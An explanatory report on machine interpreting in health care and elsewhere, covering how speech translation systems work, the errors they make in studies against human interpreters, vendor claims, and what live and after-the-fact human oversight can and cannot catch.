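# Human oversight and deskilling in AI-assisted interpreting

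## How interpreting works and what machines now do

Interpreting means conveying speech or signing in another language while the people who need it are still in conversation. Hospitals, public offices and conference organisers have long hired people to do it. They can now also buy machine interpreting, software that translates speech into another language without a human interpreter. The software usually comes with a promise that a qualified human interpreter can step in. This works only if someone notices in time that the machine has gone wrong and the interpreter is skilled enough to take over. Interpreters who lose their everyday assignments to software may also lose the practice that prepares them for difficult ones, a loss that researchers call deskilling.

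People often call both written and spoken work "translation", but oversight that works well for written translation may not be possible in spoken interpreting. A translator works on text, so a second person can correct a hospital letter before the patient reads it. Interpreting happens live, "leaving no time for human review or correction", Haynes (2026) writes in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, a report for the California Health Care Foundation.

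### Modes and delivery

In consecutive interpreting, the speaker pauses while the interpreter renders what was just said, which may be one sentence or a quarter of an hour of speech. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025), a survey by Apple researchers of what engineers could learn from human interpreters, gives a rule of thumb that the rendering should take about 75% of the original's time. In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter, typically in a soundproof booth with a microphone, talks while the speaker continues, and the audience listens through earphones.

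Simultaneous interpreters lag behind the speaker by two to five seconds on average. If they follow more closely, they have too little context and produce stilted phrasing and mistakes, while a longer lag means they risk forgetting what they heard and then rushing to catch up. Medical consultations are usually interpreted consecutively, in short turns in both directions. Sperber and colleagues largely leave out this kind of dialogue because scholars have formalised it less, so some of what engineers borrow from interpreting studies suits conferences better than clinics.

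Interpreters work on site, by phone or by video. A telephone interpreter cannot see a patient point to where it hurts or look puzzled. But remote work lets one interpreter serve a hospital and, a few minutes later, another two hundred miles away.

### What the interpreter does besides converting words

A qualified interpreter has demonstrated proficiency in both languages, interpreting skill and ethical training to the standard required by the rules of the setting. Much of that skill lies in deciding what to do when translating the words is not enough. Interpreters ask speakers to clarify, explain customs or metaphors that the listener will not know, and can refuse to work when the sound is too poor. If a speaker says "million" when the context clearly calls for "billion", a good interpreter may silently correct the slip or say that the speaker may have meant something else. Sperber and colleagues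 add that interpreters use gestures and facial expressions to manage turns and show when they are ready to begin. In a clinic, an interpreter can also tell the doctor that the patient seems to have answered a different question from the one asked.

Clinicians do not always see this part of the job. A commentary in the Australian medical publication InSight+ (2026) described hearing-care research in which many clinicians regarded interpreters as a "vocal box" that turned words in one language into words in another. Interpreters in the same research described trouble with specialised terms and with appointments whose purpose nobody had explained to them. A buyer who sees interpreters as a vocal box will probably overestimate how well a machine can replace them.

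Speech translation systems can do much less than human interpreters. They can detect when someone is talking and decide when to start and stop, and some handle several languages, but Sperber and colleagues found them highly restricted in how they can influence a conversation. Some scholars would not use the term "machine interpreting" until software can credibly do what an interpreter does in a real situation. Sperber and colleagues expect newer language models to close part of the gap, for instance by keeping a whole event in memory or learning to recover from errors. The gap had not closed by late 2026. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, Ding (2026) still treats choosing a recovery strategy to suit the circumstances as something only human interpreters achieve.

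### From one voice to another

According to Ding, most commercial systems have used a chain of separate programs, which engineers call a cascade. Suppose a nurse tells a Spanish-speaking patient, "Take fifteen milligrams with food."

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into English text. It has to separate the nurse's voice from the noise of the ward and decide where the sentence ends.
2. Machine translation turns the English text into Spanish text: "Tome quince miligramos con comida."
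3. Speech synthesis reads the Spanish aloud in an artificial voice.

Each program works only from what the previous one passes on. If the recogniser writes "fifty" for "fifteen", the translation program will produce faultless Spanish for fifty milligrams, and the voice will read out the wrong dose as smoothly as the right one. The translation step can also fail on a perfect transcript. Haynes cites earlier research on written discharge instructions in which "take with food" came out as "eat it as food". And if the nurse stresses "with" because the patient has been taking the pills on an empty stomach, the emphasis is lost at the first step, since the transcript is plain text.

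Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) name the same weaknesses in *Hearing to Translate*, along with the delay and computation involved in running one model after another. The chain has lasted because engineers can train each part on the large collections of data that exist for it, and can adapt each part separately to a new language or subject.

A direct system replaces the chain with one model that converts speech in the first language to speech in the second. Building one requires speech recordings matched with translations, which are scarce. A newer design, the speech language model, attaches an audio component to a large language model, so that the model processes sound directly and can use its broader language training. When Papi and colleagues compared six speech language models with sixteen direct and cascade systems, cascades were the most reliable overall, though the newest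 speech language models matched or beat them in various settings. They evaluated only translated text and only models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, so the results are little evidence of how the largest commercial systems perform or how a spoken rendering sounds.

*Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), which covers voice output, compared a three-step cascade with Qwen3-Omni, a speech language model. For translation into English, their automatic quality scores were close on one set of recordings, at 0.852 and 0.880. On another, the cascade dropped to 0.646 while Qwen3-Omni scored 0.838, a gap the paper attributes to errors passing from one step of the cascade to the next. For translation out of English, the systems' ranking depended on the scoring method, so neither design is clearly better overall.

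Direct systems are now on sale. The German translation company DeepL launched one, Aure v2, on 26 November 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *DeepL Unveils Aure v2, Its Fastest Voice AI Translator Yet*, reported that it was available in six languages. DeepL says that Aure v2 has half the median delay of its predecessor and beat six competitors on quality, but EconoTimes' *DeepL Launches Aure v2, Says Median Translation Delay Fell 50%* (2026) noted that the company had published neither its testing method nor the delay in seconds. In *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026), other systems' delays ranged from about 2.4 to 9.4 seconds depending on the system and the languages, and the system with the best translations was also the slower one. Machines that speak in chunks can also leave silences between them, which researchers have tended to treat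 as a side effect, according to *NaturalFlow* (2026). Listeners may take a pause of more than two seconds as a sign that something is missing.

The system's design affects oversight as well as quality. A cascade always produces a transcript and a written translation, which a bilingual person could read. A direct model can produce text alongside the speech, but it doesn't have to. Without text, a person checking the output can only compare the two voices. Buyers cannot always tell which kind they have. All five commercial products that Ding tested displayed a transcript of the source speech, but she points out that this does not establish how the products work internally.

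### Three arrangements

Discussions of "AI interpreting" often run together three arrangements that give the human very different work.

When the machine works alone, the two parties talk through the software with no interpreter on call, and any checking happens afterward. Haynes lists regular audits by clinicians and certified interpreters, and a transcript and log of every session, among the quality controls of Lexi, a Boston start-up. Such audits may improve the product, but they come too late for a patient who was told the wrong dose and has already left.

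When a human is available, the machine interprets and a qualified interpreter can take over. LanguageLine, a large American supplier of human interpreters, sells an automated interpreter with this arrangement, and the start-up No Barrier also offers escalation to a human. "Available" can mean anything from listening throughout to being reachable through a telephone queue. Availability also depends on who employs the interpreters. Haynes observes that the new AI-first companies, unlike the older suppliers, do not run their own large interpreter networks.

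With live AI prompts, a human interprets while software displays transcripts, translations, numbers or terms on a screen. Intercall, for example, shows running text in both languages to help interpreters under strain catch names and figures they might miss. In the company profile *Built to assist, not replace*, Antonyan (2026) reports that Intercall has more than 3,000 users in 18 countries, a figure best treated as the vendor's own. With such tools, the interpreter still hears the speaker and can ask questions. Ding counted performances with on-screen speech recognition as human interpreting for much the same reason, since the interpreter still made the decisions.

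*Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026), a review, reports that most work on spoken language tools concerns aids for interpreters rather than machine interpreting. Evidence that prompts help an interpreter with numbers does not show that the same software is safe when it interprets for a patient on its own.

### Where machines interpret, and why buyers want them

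Machine interpreting had become an ordinary commercial product by late 2026. Ding describes interpreting platforms adding it to services ranging from international conferences to community settings, and two of the five products she tested were features of Tencent Meeting and Microsoft Teams. Interpreters may also be asked to provide it themselves. In *When the Client Asks You to Provide AI Interpreting*, the interpreter behind the blog rpstranslations (2026) describes quoting for a team of interpreters in booths, after which the client asked for a new estimate with AI instead. The interpreter declined and advised against using AI for that event.

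Public bodies are often at an earlier stage with AI interpreting than headlines suggest. *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the Irish courts were considering AI to reduce a translation and interpreting bill of about €4 million a year. The Carlow Nationalist's *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* (2026) reported that the Dublin hospital hired interpreters that many times in a year, about 26 times a day, and was asking IT companies for quotations. In the United States, No Barrier claims in its materials to have more than 150 sites in 12 states. Yet two of the Californian organisations Haynes studied, Asian Health Services and the Health Plan of San Joaquin, used AI for documents but not for interpreting, and federal rules restrict its use in clinical conversations.

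Monash Health, a Melbourne public health service with 24,000 staff, is an example of cautious deployment. In June 2026 it announced that it was developing and testing a live translation tool with the company Heidi. *Partnering to develop and rollout world-leading AI language translation tool in hospitals*, by Monash Health, reports that 45% of its patients speak a language other than English at home, and that the tool will at first cover ten commonly spoken languages in consultations and on the wards. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*, the tool is meant to support day-to-day communication without replacing interpreters, who remain for complex care and sensitive conversations. The announcement does not specify who decides when a routine conversation has become sensitive. *Co-designing an AI-supported interpreting & translation application*,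 an April conference poster by three Monash staff, Jedwab, Plecic and Yap (2026), cites increasing demand on the interpreter service as the reason for such a tool.

Health care buyers most readily give waiting times as their reason for using AI interpreting. Boostlingo's *Three in Four Healthcare Leaders Would Turn to AI* (2026) surveyed 123 healthcare leaders about routine, lower-risk conversations. Only one in five would use AI immediately, even with safeguards, but about three in four would consider it after a five-minute wait. Boostlingo sells AI interpreting, and the survey covers only what managers say they would do. On actual waits, Metro North Health's *On-demand video interpreter service reducing barriers to healthcare*, which describes a trial of a human service in a Queensland emergency department, cites an average of 36 seconds across all languages in a similar trial elsewhere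 in Australia. Such averages can hide longer waits for rarer languages. In *Medical Interpreting Where AI Makes Sense. Where it doesn't*, Heldenberg (2026), co-founder of No Barrier, describes a hypothetical clinic whose phone line finds a Spanish interpreter in under a minute but takes twelve to fifteen minutes to find a Haitian Creole one. The example comes from a seller, though the pattern is plausible.

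According to Haynes, interpreting by phone in American health care costs $2 to $5 a minute, so interpreting a twenty-minute consultation would cost $40 to $100. Video typically costs more, and on-site interpreting costs about $45 to $150 or more an hour, with a minimum charge. Vendors claim that AI-assisted workflows cut costs by 50% to 70%, but that figure includes work on written documents and depends on how much human checking remains. Jeffrey Miller of the Health Plan of San Joaquin told Haynes that quality would be overlooked if cost and speed became the focus.

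Machine interpreting is most appealing for rare languages, but at present it is perhaps least suited to them. Contra Costa Health in California has 11 full-time interpreters, struggles to cover nights, and has received emergency and maternity patients whose languages even its outside supplier could not provide. For such patients, the alternative to a machine may be no interpreter at all. But machine translation tends to be worst in the languages with the least data, and products usually start with widely spoken ones. Monash's ten languages compare with the 29 languages and dialects that its 70 staff interpreters cover, according to Monash Health's *Interpreter services*, and with more than 130 spoken in its area. Hospitals may well start by using machines for conversations for which they already have interpreters.

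### Sign languages

The usual process for machine interpreting suits sign languages poorly. They are full languages with their own grammar, and Auslan, the sign language of Australia, is not a signed form of English. The process starts with speech recognition, which is no use for interpreting from signing because the system has to read hands, face and body from video. Sign languages also have no written form in general use, so developers lack the vast amounts of text used to train ordinary translation software. Collections of signed video with reliable translations are small by comparison. While Monash Health was preparing software for spoken languages, it responded to 60 to 70 Auslan requests a month by stationing an interpreter on site, in a pilot described in its *Auslan interpreter improving hospital experiences for Deaf and hard of hearing patients*.

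Deaf people have also had their own debate about automation. In early 2024 an American advisory group published a report on a survey of people who use American Sign Language interpreting. *Sign Language Interpreting Leaders Chart a Path for Ethical AI*, the Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force's announcement of the report, says respondents gave nearly equal weight to the quality of the technology and to its social side, including whether hearing people are ready for it. They asked what a person should do when they realise the other party has misunderstood, and who sets the standard a system must meet before it leaves the laboratory. The announcement attributes this wariness to a century of inventions aimed at deaf people, some of which succeeded and some of which failed.

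## The errors that machine interpreting makes

Someone who oversees a machine interpreter needs to be able to recognize its mistakes. It helps to sort them by where they start, how much harm they could do and how easily a listener could spot them, because an error that sounds normal may be more dangerous than one that sounds ridiculous.

### Where errors start

Hearing errors begin in speech recognition. Ding played the five systems in her study a speech in which Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, mentioned "the raw computing power". One system recognised "raw" as "rule" and translated the phrase into Chinese as computing power that has rules. Software can also recognise every word but lose track of who said it. In an interview from the same experiment, the guest said "thank you for having me" and the host replied "Not at all". One system merged the two remarks into a Chinese sentence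 giving thanks for not having the guest attend in person. None of the five distinguished between speakers in its output, so they could make the same mistake many times in a consultation where a relative joins in.

The software can make translation errors even when it has the right words. The guest in that interview, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, described models becoming more capable every few months and said "that march has just been constant". Four of the five systems translated "march" as the month, a mistake none of the 26 human interpreters made.

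Voice errors affect how a translation sounds but not its words. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested an English–Spanish clinic app and found misplaced pauses and odd emphasis in questions such as "Are you still doing the Budesonide irrigations?" When the app said that some swelling was normal, its rhythm was stiff and mechanical, which is unlikely to reassure a worried patient.

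Two faults can also combine. When Amodei mentioned "engineering leads" at his company, one of Ding's systems recognised "leads" as "leaks" and broke the sentence in the wrong place. The Chinese version contained a statement that engineering information had leaked and a question about who was responsible.

### Harmful errors and noticeable ones

A serious error is a mistake in meaning that could change a decision or cause harm. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, where a doctor's instruction, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache", came out as "If you don't have a headache every morning". A patient could easily take medicine on the wrong days as a result. In the same study, "cyst" became "swelling", which the clinician who reviewed the errors considered harmless because a cyst looks and feels much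 like a swelling.

Some errors are obvious even to listeners who cannot tell what the speaker said. Sunak described how quickly Google's Sycamore quantum computer could solve a maths problem. In one system's Chinese version, Google became a towering tree and the world had been spinning for 10,000 years.

Other errors produce sentences that make perfect sense. A patient in Taiwan was worried that their head kept feeling heavy and foggy. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that two of the three tools they tested produced Japanese in which the head was swollen. A Japanese doctor would have no reason to doubt the sentence and might start looking for a swelling. Briva-Iglesias warns that fluent output is not the same as clinically safe communication. Ding suspects that the risk may be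 greatest where machines perform best, since good Chinese gives listeners no hint of a distortion, though she did not test this on listeners.

### A clinic app against certified interpreters

Singh and colleagues compared the LingualAI app with two certified medical interpreters. They scripted three ear, nose and throat consultations, 33 lines in all, and had two pairs of native speakers record them. The app and the interpreters translated the recordings, and nine bilingual clinicians scored the resulting audio on twelve qualities, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Nobody told the clinicians which clips came from the app, though they may have recognized its synthetic voice.

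The researchers used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is worse than the established one by more than a tolerable amount. They set that amount at 0.30 points beforehand. For each quality, they subtracted the app's average score from the interpreters' and used the spread of the scores to calculate the largest plausible true gap. LingualAI passed only if that gap was below 0.30.

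| Quality | Average gap in the interpreters' favour | Upper limit | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 0.07 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Meaning | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Vocabulary | 0.18 | 0.32 | No |
| Grammar | 0.21 | 0.34 | No |
| Cultural appropriateness | 0.39 | 0.64 | No |
| Pacing | 0.40 | 0.55 | No |
| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| Overall quality | 0.58 | 0.81 | No |
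| Prosody (rhythm and intonation) | 0.59 | 0.81 | No |
| Clinical confidence | 0.61 | 0.84 | No |
| Fluency | 1.13 | 1.49 | No |

LingualAI failed the test on grammar. Its average gap from the interpreters, 0.21, was within the margin, but the researchers could not rule out a true gap of 0.34, which was outside it. The app clearly failed on fluency, where it averaged 3.72 and the interpreters 4.86. When the researchers tried a stricter margin of 0.20 on the first two scenarios, it passed only on terminology.

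LingualAI scored well on passing on meaning, but an average score can hide serious errors. Suppose software renders 32 of 33 lines perfectly and reverses the meaning of the other, scoring 1 instead of 5 on that line. The average falls by only about 0.12, well inside the margin, even if the reversed line is the one about the dose. There is no sign that LingualAI made such an error. Singh and colleagues reviewed the audio and the raters' comments and found that most remaining errors concerned delivery. But a buyer who saw only the averages could not rule one out. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, therefore proposes safety tests in which good scores elsewhere cannot make up for a critical failure. In his hypothetical case, a system for Somali-speaking patients recovering from surgery is kept out of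 use because it misses one warning sign. Nobody has yet tried the scheme in practice.

The clinicians also disagreed with one another a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.31. They had no practice round to align their standards, and their number dropped from eight in the first scenario to four in the third as they grew tired. Most scores were 5, and alpha tends to be lower when scores vary little.

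Random disagreement among raters makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass, because it widens the range of plausible gaps. But if raters miss real differences, the two averages move closer together and the app passes more easily. These raters could hear differences, since they scored the app and the interpreters more than a point apart on fluency. However, their agreement on meaning was only 0.37, so the app's pass on meaning is weaker evidence than its failure on fluency.

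The researchers work at UTHealth Houston, which developed LingualAI. They openly report its failures and say their results do not support replacing certified interpreters. Still, the conditions suited the software, because native speakers read from scripts without ward noise or interruptions. The app took 9.7 seconds on average to deliver each message. They describe this as within a normal conversational pause, which seems generous.

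### Speech from real clinics

Feinberg and colleagues took 14 passages of doctors' unscripted speech from recordings of real outpatient visits, including every "um" and abandoned sentence. A researcher read each passage aloud into the Google Translate app on an iPhone, once for each of six languages. Interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators who had not seen the English then translated all the results back into English. Two researchers looked for departures from the original, and a clinician with 25 years' experience decided which ones mattered, without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced them.

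The clinician found clinically significant errors in 28 of the app's 84 passages (33.3%) and in 4 of the interpreters' (4.8%). These rates are per passage, not per sentence, and passages averaged 78.5 words, perhaps half a minute of speech.

| Language | Google Translate: passages clinically wrong, of 14 | Interpreter: passages clinically wrong, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
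| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |

The figures for single languages are shaky. The interpreters had completed four-week medical interpreting courses, but none held national certification, and the Amharic interpreter made more language errors than the app did. For Burmese and Swahili, the paper lists more clinically wrong passages from the app than linguistically wrong ones, even though the clinician was supposed to review only passages that already contained a language error. The language column may leave out partial errors. Translating everything back into English could also have added mistakes to both the app's and the interpreters' results. Even so, these problems seem unlikely to account for the whole difference between 28 and 4.

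The accuracy of AI also varies by language in written translation. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (2025), AI and professional translators each made clinically important errors in 7% of the Spanish sections. In Somali, the AI made them in 92% of sections and the professionals in 13%. In Chinese, the rates were 52% for the AI and 20% for the professionals, and in Vietnamese they were 41% and 14%. These figures do not apply directly to interpreting, but they are a reason not to assume that a product that is accurate in Spanish will be accurate in Somali.

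Language models that use more context may avoid some of these mistakes. Chao and colleagues recorded 2,450 exchanges from 20 heart and lung consultations at a Taiwanese hospital and translated them into Japanese with ChatGPT (running the GPT-4o model), Google Translate and UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app. Eight medical interpreters rated the accuracy of 40 exchanges from 0 to 5. The median score was 5 for ChatGPT and 2 for each of the other tools. When a relative stumbled over the Chinese for "kidney index", meaning a test result, Google Translate and UD Talk both translated it as "kidney index finger". ChatGPT correctly translated it as kidney function values.

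The study is mainly a test of translation. ChatGPT and Google Translate received typed transcripts, so neither was tested on clinic audio. Only UD Talk worked from speech, and that speech was a research assistant reading the transcripts aloud. UD Talk relies largely on Google's translation technology, and its output matched Google Translate's word for word in 87% of exchanges, so it apparently had little trouble recognising one careful reader. The study did not compare the tools with a human interpreter. The researchers also excluded exchanges that all three tools translated identically, so the scores for the 40 they used do not describe a typical consultation. In a separate satisfaction rating by 14 Japanese speakers, ChatGPT has the top score in the text but UD Talk has it in the table, probably because someone swapped the columns.

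The interpreters liked how ChatGPT tidied up broken sentences and made implied meanings clear, but this can go too far. In the kidney example, the relative said that the patient really could not have any more injections. In ChatGPT's Japanese version, the relative had been told that injections were absolutely out of the question, which is not in the original. A doctor might well act differently on hearing that a colleague had already ruled injections out. The paper presents ChatGPT's translation as the correct version.

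### Distorting and leaving out

Of these 2026 studies, Ding's gives the most detail on how people and machines fail in simultaneous interpreting. She used two passages from Sunak's prepared speech and two from the Amodei interview. Fourteen professionals and twelve advanced students interpreted them into Chinese, half of the time with speech recognition on screen. Ding and another experienced conference interpreter then tallied errors in meaning, counting five minor errors as one major error.

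The best system outperformed 22 of the 26 people on the first prepared passage and 21 on the second. On the two interview passages it outperformed only 3 and 6, although another system outperformed 10 on the second. The two weakest systems scored below every person on all four passages. Each type of speech came from a single recording, so the speaker or the pace may explain part of the difference. The scores do not measure delay or voice, and they apply to the products as of February 2026.

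The systems and the interpreters made similar numbers of errors overall, but of different kinds. On the second prepared passage, the best system made four major errors of meaning and no minor omissions. The eight best interpreters averaged 1.2 major errors of meaning, 5.9 minor omissions and 4.5 items dropped from lists. In the first interview passage, the five systems averaged 12.8 major errors of meaning and 0.8 major omissions, while the humans averaged about 4 major errors of meaning and 3.1 major omissions. Skilled interpreters under pressure drop details to protect the main point, whereas the software keeps nearly everything and gets some of it wrong. The software's errors are usually worse for the listener, who can ask about something missing but has no reason to question a false statement that sounds complete.

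Earlier work had suggested this trade-off. *Towards the evaluation of automatic simultaneous speech translation from a communicative perspective* (Fantinuoli and Prandi, 2021) compared a Microsoft system with human interpreters on five two-minute extracts, from English into Italian. Six raters found the interpreters easier to understand and the machine slightly more informative. The sample was very small, and Fantinuoli was affiliated with KUDO, an interpreting company.

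Ding also checked whether the machines' major errors were already present in the English transcript on screen. On the prepared passage, between 62.5% and 87.9% of major errors began with speech recognition, depending on the system. In the interview, the figure was only 18.2% for the system that had done best on the prepared passage. Most of its major errors there came from mistranslating words it had recognised correctly. Someone who knows only English could catch many of the recognition errors by reading the transcript, but not the mistranslations.

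### Human interpreters' own mistakes

Human interpreters make many errors too, as sellers of machine interpreting rightly point out. NoBarrier AI summarises two studies of medical interpreting. One counted about 31 errors per consultation, 19 of them with possible clinical consequences. The other counted 27, of which two were highly significant. The gap between 19 and two suggests that the number of consequential errors depends heavily on how researchers define them. Error rates also depend on who is interpreting. Feinberg and colleagues cite earlier findings that relatives and untrained staff make clinically important errors more often than professionals do, and Medical Xpress' *Trained medical interpreters can reduce errors in care for patients* (2015) reports a similar finding from research on Spanish-speaking patients. An error rate that combines professionals with relatives and untrained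 staff is not a fair benchmark for a qualified interpreter.

Skill also varies within the profession. On Ding's second prepared passage, the eight best performers averaged 1.5 major omissions and the eight worst averaged 9. She also cites research by Ioannidis on English–Greek speeches in which a human interpreter made 49 errors and a machine made 28. Their rates of major errors were much closer, at 1.9 per thousand words for the human and 1.4 for the machine. The machine translated written text, so it could not make speech recognition errors.

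An interpreter's error can also persist after the conversation ends. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) found that, in simulated English–Spanish consultations, AI scribes (software that writes clinical notes from recorded conversations) copied interpreters' errors into the notes. Errors from machine interpreting could presumably enter notes the same way.

Two vendors say that their software outperforms human interpreters. NoBarrier AI reports better performance overall, particularly fewer omissions and fewer mistakes with medical terms. The claim about omissions fits Ding's finding that machines leave out very little, but a simple count of errors can make such software look safer than it is. If a dropped adjective and a reversed instruction each count as one error, the more complete interpretation may score better even though it is more dangerous.

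Opalite Health, a start-up, describes its translation quality as "proven to be superior to certified medical interpreters", but its launch statement cites no study or data. Voice AI Space's *Opalite Health*, a product listing, refers to a clinical evaluation in which the software made over 90% fewer errors than certified interpreters in Cantonese, Mandarin and Spanish. That figure is only a sales claim until Opalite supplies the details a hospital would need to judge it: what counted as an error, how many of the errors were serious, and whether the software had to work from live speech.

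### Saying "I'm not sure"

An interpreter who is unsure whether the doctor said fifteen or fifty will ask. In *Bridging the Usability Gap*, Fantinuoli (2026) argues that current machine interpreting systems have no comparable way to seek clarification. When the sound is poor or a phrase is ambiguous, they typically deliver the most probable translation in the same confident voice as everything else, and the listener gets no sign that it was a guess. He considers this a safety problem in medical and legal settings.

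His remedy is software that tracks its confidence in both recognition and translation, and uses it to choose whether to carry on, hedge, leave something out or ask the speaker to repeat it. He drafts sample instructions for a language model to paraphrase cautiously, add a word such as "approximately" or omit the doubtful part if recognition confidence falls below 0.75 or estimated translation quality falls below 0.6. He stresses that the thresholds would need adjusting for each setting. The choice of response matters at least as much as the thresholds. "Approximately fifty milligrams" is no safer than "fifty milligrams" when the doctor said fifteen, and leaving out the dose creates a different danger. For a prescription, asking the speaker to repeat the dose is the only sensible option of the four.

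Some newer products reportedly check their own output. The California Health Care Foundation (2026) credits large language models with adding "basic safety checks" to interpreting tools. According to Voice AI Space, an Opalite component called Guardian flags errors as they occur and has the software translate again. Singh and colleagues say LingualAI monitors its own confidence and allows a handover to a certified interpreter when that confidence is low, but their experiment did not test this feature. If these checks work, they improve on the systems Fantinuoli describes. None of these descriptions shows how many serious errors the checks catch, or whether the patient and doctor learn that a sentence was doubtful before they act on it.

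A confidence score can only help with errors to which the software assigns low confidence. The systems that translated Amodei's "march" as the month had apparently recognised the word correctly, so a warning about poor recognition would not have helped.

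## What human oversight can mean for live speech

A hospital can use "human oversight" to mean a committee that approved the interpreting software before it was used or an interpreter who is listening to a consultation as it happens. Only the interpreter could correct a wrong dose during the consultation. The difference matters because the software often doesn't indicate when its output is uncertain, so people have to notice its errors themselves.

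### Five jobs under one name

| Form of oversight | Who acts | What they can see | Can they prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | A committee, manager or regulator | Test results and proposed uses, but no actual conversation | Yes, by refusing a use |
| Review before release | A qualified translator or interpreter | The whole source and the whole draft | Yes, if they catch the error |
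| Live monitoring | A bilingual person following the session | Both languages as the conversation happens | Partly, since the listener has usually heard the error before the monitor can act |
| Human on standby | A qualified interpreter waiting elsewhere | Nothing, until someone calls | Only after the call |
| Audit afterwards | Reviewers working from recordings or logs | Whatever the system stored | Rarely for that patient, but possibly for later ones |

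Requiring approval before AI is used can keep it out of a conversation. Haynes reports that county policy at Contra Costa Health requires a human in the loop for all direct communication with patients, though clinicians have some discretion in emergencies when no interpreter is available. Aliados Health, a network of 14 community health centres in Northern California, is setting up a committee to vet vendors, define acceptable uses and clarify who is liable before its clinics adopt AI translation.

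A committee can easily approve software too broadly. State officials in California told Haynes that accuracy figures are more useful when vendors break them down by language and type of content. They gave the example of a model that is 95% accurate on Spanish discharge summaries but falls below 80% on culturally sensitive mental health material in Hmong or Tagalog. Approval can also go out of date, because the vendor may update the software afterwards.

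Live monitoring is rarer and harder to define. Opalite, the start-up whose accuracy claims lack published detail, says that staff can view and correct its translations as they happen. That would be live monitoring if the staff know both languages and their corrections reach the patient. A correction that appears only on a screen does little for someone who has already heard the machine's voice, so the monitor needs a way to speak into the conversation. Monitoring is also expensive, because one monitor per consultation costs about as much as one interpreter. A monitor who covers several consultations at once only samples them.

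### Why a discharge letter can wait and a conversation cannot

Review before release can work well, as it does at Children's Hospital Los Angeles. According to Haynes, about 70% of the hospital's patients speak Spanish, and its interpreters used to spend up to two hours translating the summary and educational material for a single discharge. They managed roughly four discharges a day while families waited. Staff now paste the English into the website of Jaide Health, a Boston start-up whose software drafts the Spanish. An interpreter corrects and finalises the draft before the family receives it. The work takes 5 to 10 minutes, and every interpreter at the hospital now uses the tool for written discharge instructions.

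The vendor, Jaide, ran the quality evaluation itself, using feedback from the hospital's interpreters. The interpreters rated more than 99% of the Spanish discharge summaries "medically acceptable", and most of their edits concerned style. This figure applies to written Spanish. An occasional draft may still be unacceptable, so the interpreter reads every one.

The hospital saves time because reading a page is much faster than translating it. Reviewing speech doesn't save time in the same way, because listening takes about as long as speaking. Suppose a doctor talks for ten seconds and the machine's Spanish version lasts eight. A reviewer has to listen to all eight seconds in private before approving it, and the patient then needs another eight to hear it. The reviewer understood the doctor and speaks Spanish, so she could have interpreted the sentence herself in the time she spent checking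 it. Reading the machine's translation on a screen would be quicker, but she would still have to be there for every turn of a twenty-minute consultation.

If review happens without that delay, the patient hears an error before the monitor can correct it, and the conversation builds on it. Suppose a doctor asks, "Have you stopped the tablets?" and the patient hears an instruction to stop them. The patient says yes, and the machine translates the answer correctly. The doctor now believes the patient had already stopped, while the patient goes home and stops. A monitor who steps in has to correct what each person believes the other said, whereas an interpreter correcting a letter deals with one finished text.

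The Los Angeles results also cover only translation from clinicians' written English into Spanish. In a consultation, the machine must translate the patient's speech into English too. *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* (Lopez Vera, 2026) cites systematic reviews in which accuracy was substantially lower in that direction, particularly for non-European languages. *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) adds that most studies of AI translation in health care have tested written material, and that evidence for safe use in live conversation remains limited.

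Speech written in advance is an exception. A translator can check the translation of standard instructions on preparing for a colonoscopy, and the hospital can then play the approved recording to hundreds of patients. Haynes proposes allowing machines to deliver standardised material on their own once a human has validated the translation. But nobody has checked the machine's answer when a patient interrupts the recording to ask whether to keep taking a blood thinner.

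### When someone is present but cannot help

When a machine interprets between a nurse who speaks only English and a Vietnamese-speaking patient, the nurse can see on the screen when the software has misheard her. She can also notice that the patient looks baffled and stop the session. But she cannot tell whether the Vietnamese is right, because the software can mistranslate an accurate English transcript, as Ding's tests showed. Her ability to stop the session is useful, but calling her a monitor would be misleading.

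It is harder to decide whether someone who knows a little Vietnamese can monitor the interpreting. In *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), the US Department of Health and Human Services warns hospitals that bilingual employees' own descriptions of their proficiency are not enough to qualify them to interpret. The warning concerns interpreters, but hospitals should hold monitors to at least the same standard, since a monitor has to compare two versions of a sentence while the next one is being spoken.

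Even an excellent standby interpreter may fail to protect the patient if they join only when called, because the patient, the clinician or the software has to notice the problem first. A hospital that relies on standby interpreters should be able to name the person responsible for noticing problems.

An audit a week later may uncover that a patient was told the wrong dose, but only after the patient has taken it seven times. The audit can still help if the auditor has a duty to contact the patient or the authority to suspend the product in that language. If the auditor only adds the error to a quarterly quality score, the audit records the harm without addressing it. Most audits also cover only a sample of sessions, so reviewers who check one session in twenty will miss any errors in the other nineteen.

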